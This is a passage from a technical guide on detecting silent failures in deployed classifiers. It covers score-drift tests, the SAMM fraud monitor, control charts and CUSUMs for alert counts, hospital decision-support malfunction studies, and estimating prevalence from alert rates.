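The chi-square test also detects the change, because one of its three bands happens to begin at the threshold. If the operator had instead used ten equal-sized bands, which Karasan and Hekimoğlu consider suitable for credit scores, the top band would contain the 2,780 alerts and 7,220 other cases. If the 400 positives spread evenly over the nine lower bands, the chi-square result would be about 9, below the limit of 16.9, and the test would detect the drop only about half the time.

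Measures of the whole distribution can therefore miss a change confined to the tail. An operator who uses them should put a band edge at the threshold and test the share above it separately. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe another option, which is to measure the largest relative change in any band. Each operator sets a limit for this change based on how serious the consequences of an inaccurate model would be. In the example, the largest change is 14%, in the high band. However, small bands can show large relative changes by chance.

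Some divergences, such as the Rényi divergence, have an adjustable setting that changes how much weight rare bands get. In Ba's simulations, the Rényi divergence at setting 2 detected a small change in a rare category 31% of the time, against 16% for a common alternative. But elsewhere in the paper Ba recommends setting 1/2 for such changes, so it would be unwise to rely on either setting without trying it on past data.

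Even a clear result does not identify the cause, because a 50% drop in prevalence would give nearly the same result in every row of the table.

### Significant but harmless changes

Large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning chance would produce such a difference about once in 670 comparisons. They think most practitioners would not call this population unstable. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits used for decades. The sixes in its training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set. The difference has a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but their own check indicated that it was harmless.

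A harmless change can produce a stronger test result than a harmful one. Suppose 1,000 of the invented classifier's negatives move from the low band to the middle band, perhaps because a new type of payment scores slightly higher. No case crosses the threshold, so the classifier makes the same errors as before. But the KS distance is 0.010, over the limit of 0.006, and the chi-square result is about 64, twice as high as when sensitivity halved.

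One way to avoid trivial alarms is to measure the size of a change rather than its statistical significance. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size that compares the change in each band's share with how much individual cases vary, then takes a weighted average over the bands. It doesn't grow with the sample size, and they suggest ignoring values below 0.1. The lender's change scores 0.01, so it is correctly ignored. But halving the invented classifier's sensitivity, the change that matters most, scores only 0.012 and would be ignored too, because the weighting gives most of the influence to the largest band.

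A more useful limit comes from the classifier's own history. The operator calculates the chosen measure between many pairs of ordinary past days and sees how large it usually gets. Past variation also matters for the test on the share above the threshold. If cases were independent, the daily alert count would typically vary by about 52. If it instead varies by 200, because of weekends or sales, the typical difference between two days is about 283, and a drop of 400 is no longer unusual. Control charts, the subject of the next section, build this ordinary variation into their limits.

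Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who tests ten regions separately at the 5% level each day will get at least one false alarm on about 40% of days, if the regions are independent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes each test less sensitive. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but his detailed results list the same number with and without it, so they don't show how much it helps.

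To find out whether a shift does any harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new period, and checking how well the original classifier does on them. In one of their experiments, a model trained to recognise objects from one set of angles was tested on the same objects from other angles. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the model's accuracy held up. The check required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. It would be less informative when positives are rare, because the labelled cases might include few or none.

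### Comparisons of the methods

The main experimental support for testing scores rather than inputs comes from Rabanser and colleagues. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and altered the test sets in ways such as adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. They then ran each detection method on between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered sets and recorded how often it detected the change. To test the image classifier's scores, they ran a KS test on the score for each of its ten classes and applied the Bonferroni correction.

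| New images | Classifier's scores | Raw pixels | Classifier's final decisions | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 22% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 57% | 67% |

Of the methods in the table, testing the scores worked best at every sample size. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it has to train on half of them before it can test anything.

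Tests on the scores also did much better than tests on the final decisions. In the example above, a test on alerts alone was the most sensitive because only 0.4% of the invented classifier's cases moved, whereas most of the alterations here affected between 10% and 100% of the images. It takes little compute to run both a test on the scores, which detects broad changes that leave most decisions intact, and a test at the threshold, which detects narrow ones.

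Even the best method failed to detect the removal of images of one class, the alteration closest to a prevalence shift, 60% of the time with 1,000 images and 30% of the time with 10,000. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* repeated three of the study's other methods and matched the original detection rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, its KS tests detected the removal of a class at most 27% of the time on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. It didn't repeat the test on the classifier's scores, so it doesn't confirm the original study's main result.

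Researchers still use tests on model outputs as a baseline for newer methods (Nguyen and colleagues; *When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). Singh's more recent comparison covers tabular data, which is closer to fraud or credit scoring than images are. He gradually shifted the ages in the census dataset. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a shift, a domain classifier on up to 46%, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features at once, on almost none. He used one dataset and default settings, and tested inputs rather than scores. His KS tests also gave false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days a month, although a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5. For these reasons, his exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

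No test on scores can detect a change that leaves the scores the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can shift while the outputs keep the same distribution, although they think this is unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it. Fraudsters do try to cause such shifts, so *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* adds a test on the classifier's internal representation of each input, which can change even if the scores do not.

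### SAMM, a monitor for payment fraud

Most of these comparisons use artificial changes, but *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) tests a monitor called SAMM on real payments. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. They designed SAMM to catch sudden changes that happen over a few hours to a few days, before any labels arrive.

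SAMM keeps two sliding windows of scores. The target window holds the scores of the most recent transactions, as many as arrive in half a day on average. The reference window holds the three days' worth before that. For the invented classifier, the windows would hold 50,000 and 300,000 scores. With every new transaction, SAMM recalculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two windows. Pinto and colleagues also tried the KS distance and two related measures and found no substantial difference, apart from more noise in some cases.

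By default, SAMM raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds the 95th percentile of its past values. To avoid storing all those values, it keeps a fixed number of bins and adjusts their edges after each new value so that every bin holds about the same number of values. The edges then approximate the percentiles. The threshold adapts to how much each stream normally varies, but even in a stable stream the divergence will exceed it about 5% of the time, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong.

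To explain an alarm, SAMM trains a domain classifier to tell transactions in the target window from those in the reference window, using their features as well as their scores. It first discards features that track time, such as a running transaction number, because these would separate the windows without explaining anything. The alarm report then lists the most important features and the 100 transactions most typical of the target window. It also includes a validation plot of how the divergence changes as SAMM removes the top-ranked transactions, compared with removing random ones. If the top-ranked transactions caused the alarm, removing them should make the divergence fall faster.

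Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on five fraud detection datasets with more than 22 million transactions over seven to eight months. Three came from a transport company (dataset A) and two from an online shop (dataset B). They had no records of when real changes had occurred, so they asked data scientists who worked with the data to judge 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from periods when the divergence was close to zero. The data scientists rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the alarm was real and how clearly they could see a pattern in the transactions. They then saw the validation plot and rated their confidence again.

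The table gives the p-values for whether alarms got higher ratings than quiet periods. Below 0.05, Pinto and colleagues counted the difference as significant.

| Rating | All reports | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the alarm | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Seeing a pattern | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Confidence after the plot | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The data scientists could tell alarms from quiet periods, but the reports didn't reliably help them see what had changed. Some said they hadn't had time to study the transactions properly. The very low p-value after they saw the plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the divergence in a quiet period is already near zero and can't fall much further, so readers can tell from the plot alone which kind of report they have. The test also compared unusually high moments with unusually low ones, which is easier than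 judging borderline ones, and it couldn't reveal changes that SAMM missed.

On dataset B, the first two ratings showed no significant difference. Pinto and colleagues had expected more anomalies there and lowered the alarm threshold to the 85th percentile. One of the two streams included the release of a new model, which raised the divergence above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Halving the invented classifier's sensitivity would produce about 0.0001.) The divergence then settled at a different normal level. The lower threshold roughly suited the period after the release but was too low for the period before it, and Pinto and colleagues suspect that this caused false alarms. They left a threshold that adapts to such releases for future work. A simple way to adapt it would be to restart the percentile history with each new version, as with the reference scores.

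## Watching alert counts and the triggers behind them

The daily number of alerts is easiest to watch, but it rises and falls even when nothing is wrong. Factories have long had the same problem with counts of defective goods, and the control charts and cumulative sums they use also work for alerts. Both can miss a fault that stops one kind of alert but barely changes the total, so the operator also needs to count alerts by trigger, meaning the rule, input feature or group of cases that accounts for them.

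### Control charts for counts

A control chart plots a number over time between two limits. The operator usually sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the average from a reference period. If the daily values follow a bell curve, a stable process crosses one of the limits on 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

The textbook limits for counts come from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets the limits for a count with average λ at λ ± 3√λ, and for a rate measured over k units at λ ± 3√(λ/k). The invented classifier averages 2,780 alerts a day, so its standard deviation would be 53 and its lower limit 2,622. A fall of 400, to 2,380, is 7.6 standard deviations, so the chart would signal on the first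 day.

Real counts are rarely this steady, because paydays, sales and holidays change the underlying rate from one day to the next. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion, or extra-Poisson variation. *Shewhart Control Charts for Attributes*, part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, warns that the Poisson distribution often underestimates the variance in real data.

Suppose the invented classifier's daily count has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, or 278 alerts. The lower limit drops to 1,946, and a fall of 400 in a single day is not unusual, at 1.44 standard deviations. If the operator kept the Poisson limits, about 57% of ordinary days would fall outside them.

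Overdispersion matters most for large counts, because Poisson variation grows with the square root of the average count, while the variation from a 10% swing in the underlying rate grows in proportion to the average. For a trigger that averages 3 alerts a day, the Poisson standard deviation is 1.73, and a 10% swing raises the total standard deviation only to 1.76.

Laney charts correct for overdispersion by multiplying the Poisson standard deviation by a factor called Sigma Z. The program expresses each day's count as a number of Poisson standard deviations from the average, then estimates Sigma Z from the typical difference between one day's value and the next. According to Minitab's *Overdispersion and underdispersion*, a Sigma Z of 1 means the data need no correction. For the invented classifier, it would be about 5.3. If quiet days tend to come in runs, Sigma Z comes out too low because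 neighbouring days resemble each other, so comparing it with the ordinary standard deviation of the daily values over a few months is a useful check.

### Cumulative sums

A control chart judges each day separately, so it wastes the information in a week of slightly low counts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the shortfalls together. To watch for a drop, the operator starts the sum at zero and updates it every day:

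new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + (average − today's count) / standard deviation − k).

The allowance k keeps ordinary small shortfalls from accumulating, and the sum resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit h, which JMP's *One-Sided CUSUM Charts* calls the decision interval. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

If the hypothetical classifier raises 2,380 alerts every day, each day adds 1.44 − 0.5 = 0.94 to the sum. The sum reaches 4.70 on the fifth day and 5.64 on the sixth, when it signals.

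The documentation of SAS, another statistics program, describes how to choose k and h by the average run length, the expected number of samples before a signal. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. The table gives average run lengths for the invented classifier, assuming that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 278. Both charts signal only drops.

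| Drop in daily alerts | In standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 740 days | 940 days |
| 139 | 0.5 | 161 days | 38 days |
| 278 | 1 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 400 | 1.44 | 17 days | 6 days |
| 834 | 3 | 2 days | 2.6 days |

If the drop of 400 comes from halved sensitivity, the classifier misses an extra 400 positives a day. That adds up to about 6,800 before the control chart signals and 2,400 before the CUSUM does. The control chart detects very large drops slightly sooner, and running both takes almost no extra effort.

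A CUSUM depends heavily on an accurate baseline average because it accumulates any error in it. If the true average were 2,710 instead of 2,780, false alarms would come about every 140 days instead of every 940. An average calculated from only 16 days would typically be off by that much.

JMP also describes a "head start", in which the sum begins above zero. This is useful after a repair, when the operator wants to know quickly whether the repair failed. If the sum in the example started at 2.5, it would pass 5 on the third day.

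### Weekly patterns and repeated looks

Part of the day-to-day variation is often predictable. Suppose the invented classifier averages 2,950 alerts on weekdays and 2,355 on weekend days, which still gives an overall average of 2,780 a day. This pattern alone produces a standard deviation of 269, close to the total of 278. If the operator compares weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends, the remaining standard deviation is about 71, so a fall of 400 alerts a day is 5.6 standard deviations. A plain control chart would signal a fall that large almost immediately.

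Longer cycles need the same treatment. An operator with two or three years of data can subtract the usual seasonal pattern before charting what is left. When there is less data, comparing one part of the traffic, such as a region, with the rest may help, since a public holiday affects most regions at once. *Detecting Change in Comparison to Peers in NHS Prescribing Data* (2018) applies CUSUMs to English general practices' prescribing relative to their peers, and reports that the method appears to separate random noise from lasting changes.

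A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 18 false alarms a year. This is the main reason for using three standard deviations instead of two. It is also why a CUSUM's performance is best stated as the number of days between false alarms, which already accounts for repeated daily testing.

### Alerts per case

Wheeler writes in *What About Charts for Count Data?* that every count needs a known "area of opportunity". For alerts, this is usually the number of cases that could have raised one. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The daily count rose by 43%, but the number of patients fell, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

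Their weekly figures are enough to calculate when each kind of chart would have signalled. The table gives these times in days from each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The reference period is the eight weeks before that case, which is short for setting limits.

| Week beginning | Alerts a day | Patients | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit (three standard deviations) | 1,047 | | 10.3% |
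| Day 0 | 921 | 9,830 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 911 | 8,593 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 1,042 | 6,861 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 1,363 | 6,634 | 20.5% |

The share crosses its limit in the week beginning on day 7, when the number of alerts is still slightly below its earlier average. The count crosses its own limit two weeks later. Over the eight reference weeks, the average daily count was also overdispersed, varying about 3.7 times as much as a Poisson distribution would predict, probably in part because one patient can raise an alert on several days.

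Neither chart shows that the model got worse, and the study did not measure its accuracy. Dividing by the number of patients does not correct for how ill they are. Baselines also don't transfer well between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across four health systems. Precision at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%.

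The denominator of a trigger's alert rate should include only the cases the trigger applies to. If a trigger applies only to foreign payments, and these fall by 20% after the holiday season, its alerts will probably fall by about 20% too, even if the total number of payments stays the same. The denominator should also have its own chart, because the alert rate doesn't change when a feed loses cases at random.

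### Counting alerts by trigger

Suppose payments from new devices account for 30% of the invented classifier's alerts, or 834 a day. If the whole fall of 400 comes from them, their count drops to 434 and their share of alerts to 18%. Their daily count has a standard deviation of about 88, from chance and a 10% daily swing. The drop is therefore 4.5 standard deviations and usually crosses the control limit on the first day, whereas it took an average of 17 days to detect on the chart of all alerts.

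Tracking each trigger separately helps even more with smaller triggers. If a trigger that raises 139 alerts a day stops completely, its own count is zero on the first day. On average, the control chart for the total takes 161 days to signal the change, and the CUSUM takes 38.

Triggers' shares of total alerts can mislead because they always add up to 100%. If new-device alerts doubled to 1,668 a day, a trigger that stayed at 278 a day would drop from 10% of the total to 7.7%. It is safer to chart each trigger's alerts per eligible case and use shares to find where the total changed.

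Many cases set off more than one trigger, so the operator should also count the cases on which each pair of triggers fires together. Suppose one trigger fires on 300 cases a day, and another also fires on 270 of them. If the first stops firing, the second still raises alerts on those 270 cases, so the total falls by only 30, but the number of cases on which both fire drops from 270 to zero. When many unrelated triggers change on the same day, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a data feed or a software release.

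The operator can count alerts by region, customer or technical route. If one of these groups stops producing alerts while its number of scored cases stays steady, the change is worth investigating. The operator can also compare similar triggers. If a rule for one age group stops firing while the same rule for neighbouring age groups keeps firing, a general change in the population is unlikely to be the cause.

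Learned classifiers don't have rules that fire, so the operator has to approximate triggers with feature attribution. Methods such as SHAP give each input feature a contribution to the score, and these contributions add up to the difference between that score and the average score. The operator can count the feature that contributed most to each alert as its trigger, or track each feature's average contribution over time. For example, if a location lookup fails and the system fills in a default value, location stops distinguishing payments and its contributions become much more alike. The overall alert count may hardly change if other features carry similar information. SAMM's alarm reports, which list the features that best separate recent payments from earlier ones, serve a similar purpose.

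Attributions describe how the model computed a score, not necessarily why a case is fraudulent. When two features carry nearly the same information, the split of attribution between them can be fairly arbitrary, and retraining may shift it from one to the other while the scores stay almost the same. Attributions therefore need a new reference period with every model version, just as scores do.

### How long a silence has to last

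An ordinary control chart can't detect a drop in how often a rare trigger fires. With an average of 3 alerts a day, the lower limit is 3 − 3 × 1.73 = −2.2, and no count can fall below that. The operator has to look at how long the trigger has gone without firing instead.

If alerts arrive independently, the probability of seeing none in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the number expected in that period. A trigger that averages 3 alerts a day has an e^(−3), or 5%, chance of producing none in a day. For a trigger that averages 1 a week, the chance of no alerts falls to 5% over about three weeks, when the expected number is also 3.

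A 5% chance is far too high for an operator with many triggers. With 200 triggers that each average 3 alerts a day, about ten will be silent by chance on any given day. The table shows how long a silence has to last under stricter rules.

| Rule | Alerts expected during the silence | Trigger averaging 3 a day | Trigger averaging 1 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance, one trigger checked once | 3.0 | 1 day | 3 weeks |
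| 5% chance of any false alarm among 200 triggers, checked once | 8.3 | 3 days | 8 weeks |
| At most one false alarm a year among 200 triggers, checked daily | 11.2 | 4 days | 11 weeks |

The Bonferroni correction, used in the second row, can be too strict when a single fault silences many triggers at once. The operator can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged triggers that are false alarms. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the operator lists the triggers from lowest to highest probability and compares each with its own limit. To keep the rate at 10% among 200 triggers, the limit is 0.10/200 = 0.0005 for the first trigger, 0.0010 for the second, 0.0015 for the third, and so on. The operator finds the last trigger on the list whose probability is below its limit, then flags it and all those above it.

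Suppose a broken feed silences 20 triggers that each average 3 alerts a day. The probability that any one of them would stay silent for two days by chance is e^(−6), or about 0.0025. This is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so none can be flagged under that limit. The other procedure's limit for the twentieth trigger is 0.01, so the operator can flag all 20.

These calculations don't work for alerts that come in bursts. If a trigger averages 3 alerts a day because a group of six arrives about every other day, it has a 61% chance of a silent day. Before relying on the formula, the operator should check how often the trigger went silent in the past. For a trigger that fires only a few times a year, silence is normal and is little evidence of a fault, so injected test events are a better check.

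*Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) covers overdispersion and the monitoring of many data series across large numbers of hospital trusts. Spiegelhalter converts each observation to a Z-score, a standardised measure of how far it is from its expected value, so that regulators can compare very different kinds of data and decide which trusts to inspect.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

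The most detailed evidence on silent triggers comes from hospitals, whose record systems remind doctors to order tests or warn them about drugs. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) covers four faults investigated at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The researchers estimated how many alerts each fault had added or removed by fitting a straight-line trend, adjusted for weekends, to alert counts from normal periods and comparing its predictions with the actual counts.

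| Alert | Estimated error | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | 9,774 missing | Over 3 years | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers plotted every alert |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users complained |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users complained |

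The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was much lower than this. Users quickly reported the extra alerts, which included reminders to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, but neither of the faults that removed alerts was discovered through a user's complaint.

The thyroid alert would have been hard to catch even with a chart. In November 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so no alerts were missing at first. The count then declined gradually as new patients replaced old ones. A reference period that moved forward each month would have hidden much of this decline.

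The lead alert stopped because someone, apparently by accident, added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying values, so the rule could never be true. Similar alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept firing, so comparing related triggers would have exposed the fault. The manual change log did not record the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

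They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such systems at US hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally, and it covers only those that somebody noticed.

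*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar causes at other organisations, where updated codes, software upgrades and moves between computer systems made alerts malfunction. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, some with false alerts and others with missing ones.

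### Tests of charts and other detectors

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues studied 226 alert rules at Oregon Health & Science University to find out how well control charts detect such faults (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). The data covered five years and 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule active for one month). An expert looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 rules that seemed abnormal. The team confirmed four as malfunctions and found legitimate reasons for eight, but couldn't explain the other nine, partly because the system had overwritten old versions of the rules.

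Neither staff nor users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert, about a blood thinner, fell from 60 to 100 a month to fewer than 10 after routine maintenance of a drug list. Another stopped firing because it applied to a department that no longer existed in the software. A flu vaccine reminder did not run for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. The fourth alert fired about twice as often after someone edited its rule. At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one malfunction a year.

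The team then applied control charts to the 154 rules with a stable enough history. A chart flagged a rule if its data met any of four criteria, such as a point more than three standard deviations from the average or eight points in a row on the same side of it. The charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 in this group that the expert had picked. Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%.

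Those percentages measure agreement with the expert's visual judgment, a much weaker standard than confirmed malfunctions. The charts caught three of the four confirmed malfunctions, missing only the seasonal flu reminder. Nobody investigated the 44 rules that only the charts flagged, so some may have had real faults that the expert missed. Others were probably flagged by chance. If monthly counts were independent, a stable rule with 37 months of data, the study's average, would have about a 12% chance of eight points in a row on one side.

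The charts also used raw counts. Counting the patients who could have triggered each rule would have taken too much work, so the team assumed that this number varied by less than 20%. For the invented classifier, a 20% change in the number of cases would move the daily count by 556, more than the drop of 400 that the operator wants to detect.

Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, compared six more-advanced detectors on four alerts with known malfunctions. Some look for the date that best divides a series into two parts with different averages. Others predict each value from past ones and flag large errors. Five of the six detected anomalies in the lead alert and in a reminder about pneumonia vaccination. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected anomalies in the slowly declining thyroid alert.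 This suggests that sudden and gradual faults may need different detectors, though four alerts are too few to rank them. All four had malfunctioned, so the comparison can't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise across hundreds of healthy alerts.

A detector also has to work while data are still arriving, before the data that follow a suspected change are available. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht address this by calculating a new score for the likelihood of a change with each new count.

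### Noisy alerts at the Mayo Clinic

The most recent of these hospital studies relied on people more than on statistics. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 Mayo Clinic alerts that interrupt staff until they respond. They sorted the alerts by how often staff overrode them between January and June 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable, and three had risen sharply.

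The team investigated one of the three, which warns that a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its count had risen in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no errors in its logic or changes to the software. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that a policy change was responsible, as the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around the same time. Many nurses at the site were also new and felt that the alert concerned a task outside their job. Records of scores, versions or triggers would not have contained this explanation, but a log of policy changes might have.

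Ranking alerts by volume efficiently finds the noisiest ones, but it puts silent alerts at the bottom of the list. An operator worried about missed cases should also rank triggers by how far each has fallen below its usual volume.

### From hand-written rules to learned classifiers

Most of these hospital alerts were hand-written rules, such as "the patient has taken this drug for a year and has had no thyroid test". The Epic Sepsis Model is an exception because it was trained on data. Learned classifiers probably fail for the same reasons as hand-written rules, because they rely on the same codes and data feeds and are affected by the same software upgrades. Monitoring them probably also involves the same problems with denominators, weekly patterns and large numbers of triggers.

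The detection rates are less likely to carry over to learned classifiers. Kassakian and colleagues could call an alert faulty if it no longer did what its designers intended, and they could check this by reading the rule. A learned classifier can run as designed and still miss more positives because the cases have changed. Its developers also can't tell by reading the model which cases should have raised an alert.

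Learned classifiers also tend to fail less completely than hand-written rules. A rule that loses an input it needs may stop producing alerts altogether, but a learned classifier can still use its other inputs, so many of the same cases may stay above the threshold. Suppose a trigger that accounts for 139 of the invented classifier's alerts a day falls to 110 after losing an input. Chance and a 10% daily swing give the daily count a standard deviation of 18, so the drop is 1.6 standard deviations. A control chart for that trigger would take about 12 days on average to signal, and a CUSUM about 5.

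## Telling apart a changed system, changed prevalence and changed behaviour

The tests in the last two sections show that scores or alerts have changed, but they rarely show why. To narrow down the cause, the operator reruns the known-answer inputs, then compares case counts and missing fields, then reweights the reference period to match today's mix of cases, and finally tests whether today's scores could come from the same kinds of positives and negatives in new proportions. The order matters because the later checks assume that the system and its data still work as they did. If a lookup has failed, for instance, its default values can look like a new mix of customers in those checks.

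### Rerunning the known-answer inputs

The invented classifier's alerts have fallen from 2,780 to 2,380 a day. Suppose its known-answer inputs include 200 positives, of which 160 raised alerts when the operator first recorded their scores. If a faulty release had halved the classifier's sensitivity, only about 80 would raise alerts now. If every input still gets its recorded score, the model and threshold have not changed for cases like these, and a change in the traffic or in the data that comes with it probably caused the drop.

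If the scores have changed, the operator should reverse or repair whatever changed and see whether the alerts recover. If they recover only partly, something else changed too. Until the repair takes effect, the operator can run an old version in parallel to get comparable scores for the remaining checks.

### Comparing counts and missing fields

Known-answer inputs enter the pipeline at a fixed point, so they can't reveal faults before it, such as a shop's website no longer sending the customer's location. To find these, the operator compares today's counts of cases received, cases scored and missing fields with those of the reference period. If the number of cases received is normal and the classifier scores all of them, lost cases can't explain the fall in alerts.

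The next step is to check whether the cases with missing fields account for the missing alerts. Suppose a device lookup fails for 20,000 of the invented classifier's 100,000 cases. The other 80,000 raise 2,224 alerts, the usual rate of 2.78%, but the affected cases raise only 156, or 0.78%. The whole fall of 400 alerts comes from the failed lookup. This comparison works only if the failure affects a typical mix of cases. Leest and colleagues make the same assumption when they use unaffected cases to represent the whole population. If the lookup fails mainly for one group of customers, that group may always have had a low alert rate.

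Normal counts don't rule out wrong values. If a currency conversion breaks, every amount is still present but wrong. Leest and colleagues suggest storing the source value next to the feature the pipeline computes from it. The operator can then check, for example, whether the same payment-method code still produces the same payment type.

### Reweighting the reference period

If the system and its data look sound, the mix of cases may have changed. Reweighting estimates how many alerts the reference period would have produced with today's mix. The operator divides the cases into groups, multiplies each group's alert rate in the reference period by its number of cases today, and adds the results.

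In the invented example, payments from new devices raise 834 of the 2,780 daily alerts. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 cases are payments from new devices, so their alert rate is 8.34%, compared with 2.162% for the other 90,000. If only 3,500 payments now come from new devices, the expected number of alerts is 3,500 × 0.0834 + 96,500 × 0.02162, or about 2,378, and the new mix explains essentially all of the 400-alert fall. If 8,000 payments still came from new devices, the expected number would be 2,656, and the mix would explain only 124 of the 400 missing alerts.

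With many features, the groups contain too few cases to set the weights by counting. The operator can instead set them from the output of a domain classifier. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of cases from both periods, a reference case that it gives an 80% probability of coming from today gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Leest and colleagues cap the weights at 5 so that a few unusual cases don't dominate the result. Weighting can't correct for kinds of cases that are missing from the reference period.

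Reweighting on too many features can hide a real problem. A deterministic classifier's scores depend only on its inputs, so a reference period reweighted on every input would reproduce today's alert count even if fraudsters had changed their methods. A few broad features that the positives can hardly affect are safer. In the example, new-device payments fell by 6,500 a day. With only 1,000 positives a day, most of that fall could not have come from fewer frauds or from fraudsters switching to other devices.

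A match also doesn't prove that the classifier is as accurate as before. Reweighting assumes that a case in each group is as likely to be positive as it used to be, and only labels can confirm this.

### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

If these checks leave part of the change unexplained, positives may have become rarer or commoner. The alert-rate identity gives an estimate of the new prevalence, provided that sensitivity and the false positive rate have stayed the same. Rearranging its right-hand side gives

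alert rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

For the fall in alerts, this is (0.0238 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0038 / 0.78, or 0.49%.

When positives are rare, the prevalence estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is 2.1% instead of 2%, the estimate drops from 0.49% to 0.36%. An alert rate below the false positive rate gives a negative estimate, which means at least one of the assumptions is wrong unless the shortfall is small enough to be chance. The estimate is also unstable for a weak classifier. An error in the alert rate produces an error in estimated prevalence 1.3 times as large when sensitivity is 80%, but 12.5 times as large when it is 10%.

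Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, apply the same idea to any number of classes. They call the method black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs, and they acknowledge that epidemiologists had published a version of it in 1966. The operator first uses labelled reference cases to build a confusion matrix C, in which the entry C_ij is the share of cases from true class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If today's unknown class shares are q_1, q_2 and so on, the share of today's cases that the classifier assigns to class i is

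μ_i = Σ_j C_ij × q_j.

Each class has one equation, and solving these equations together gives today's shares, q = C⁻¹μ. With two classes, this is the formula above.

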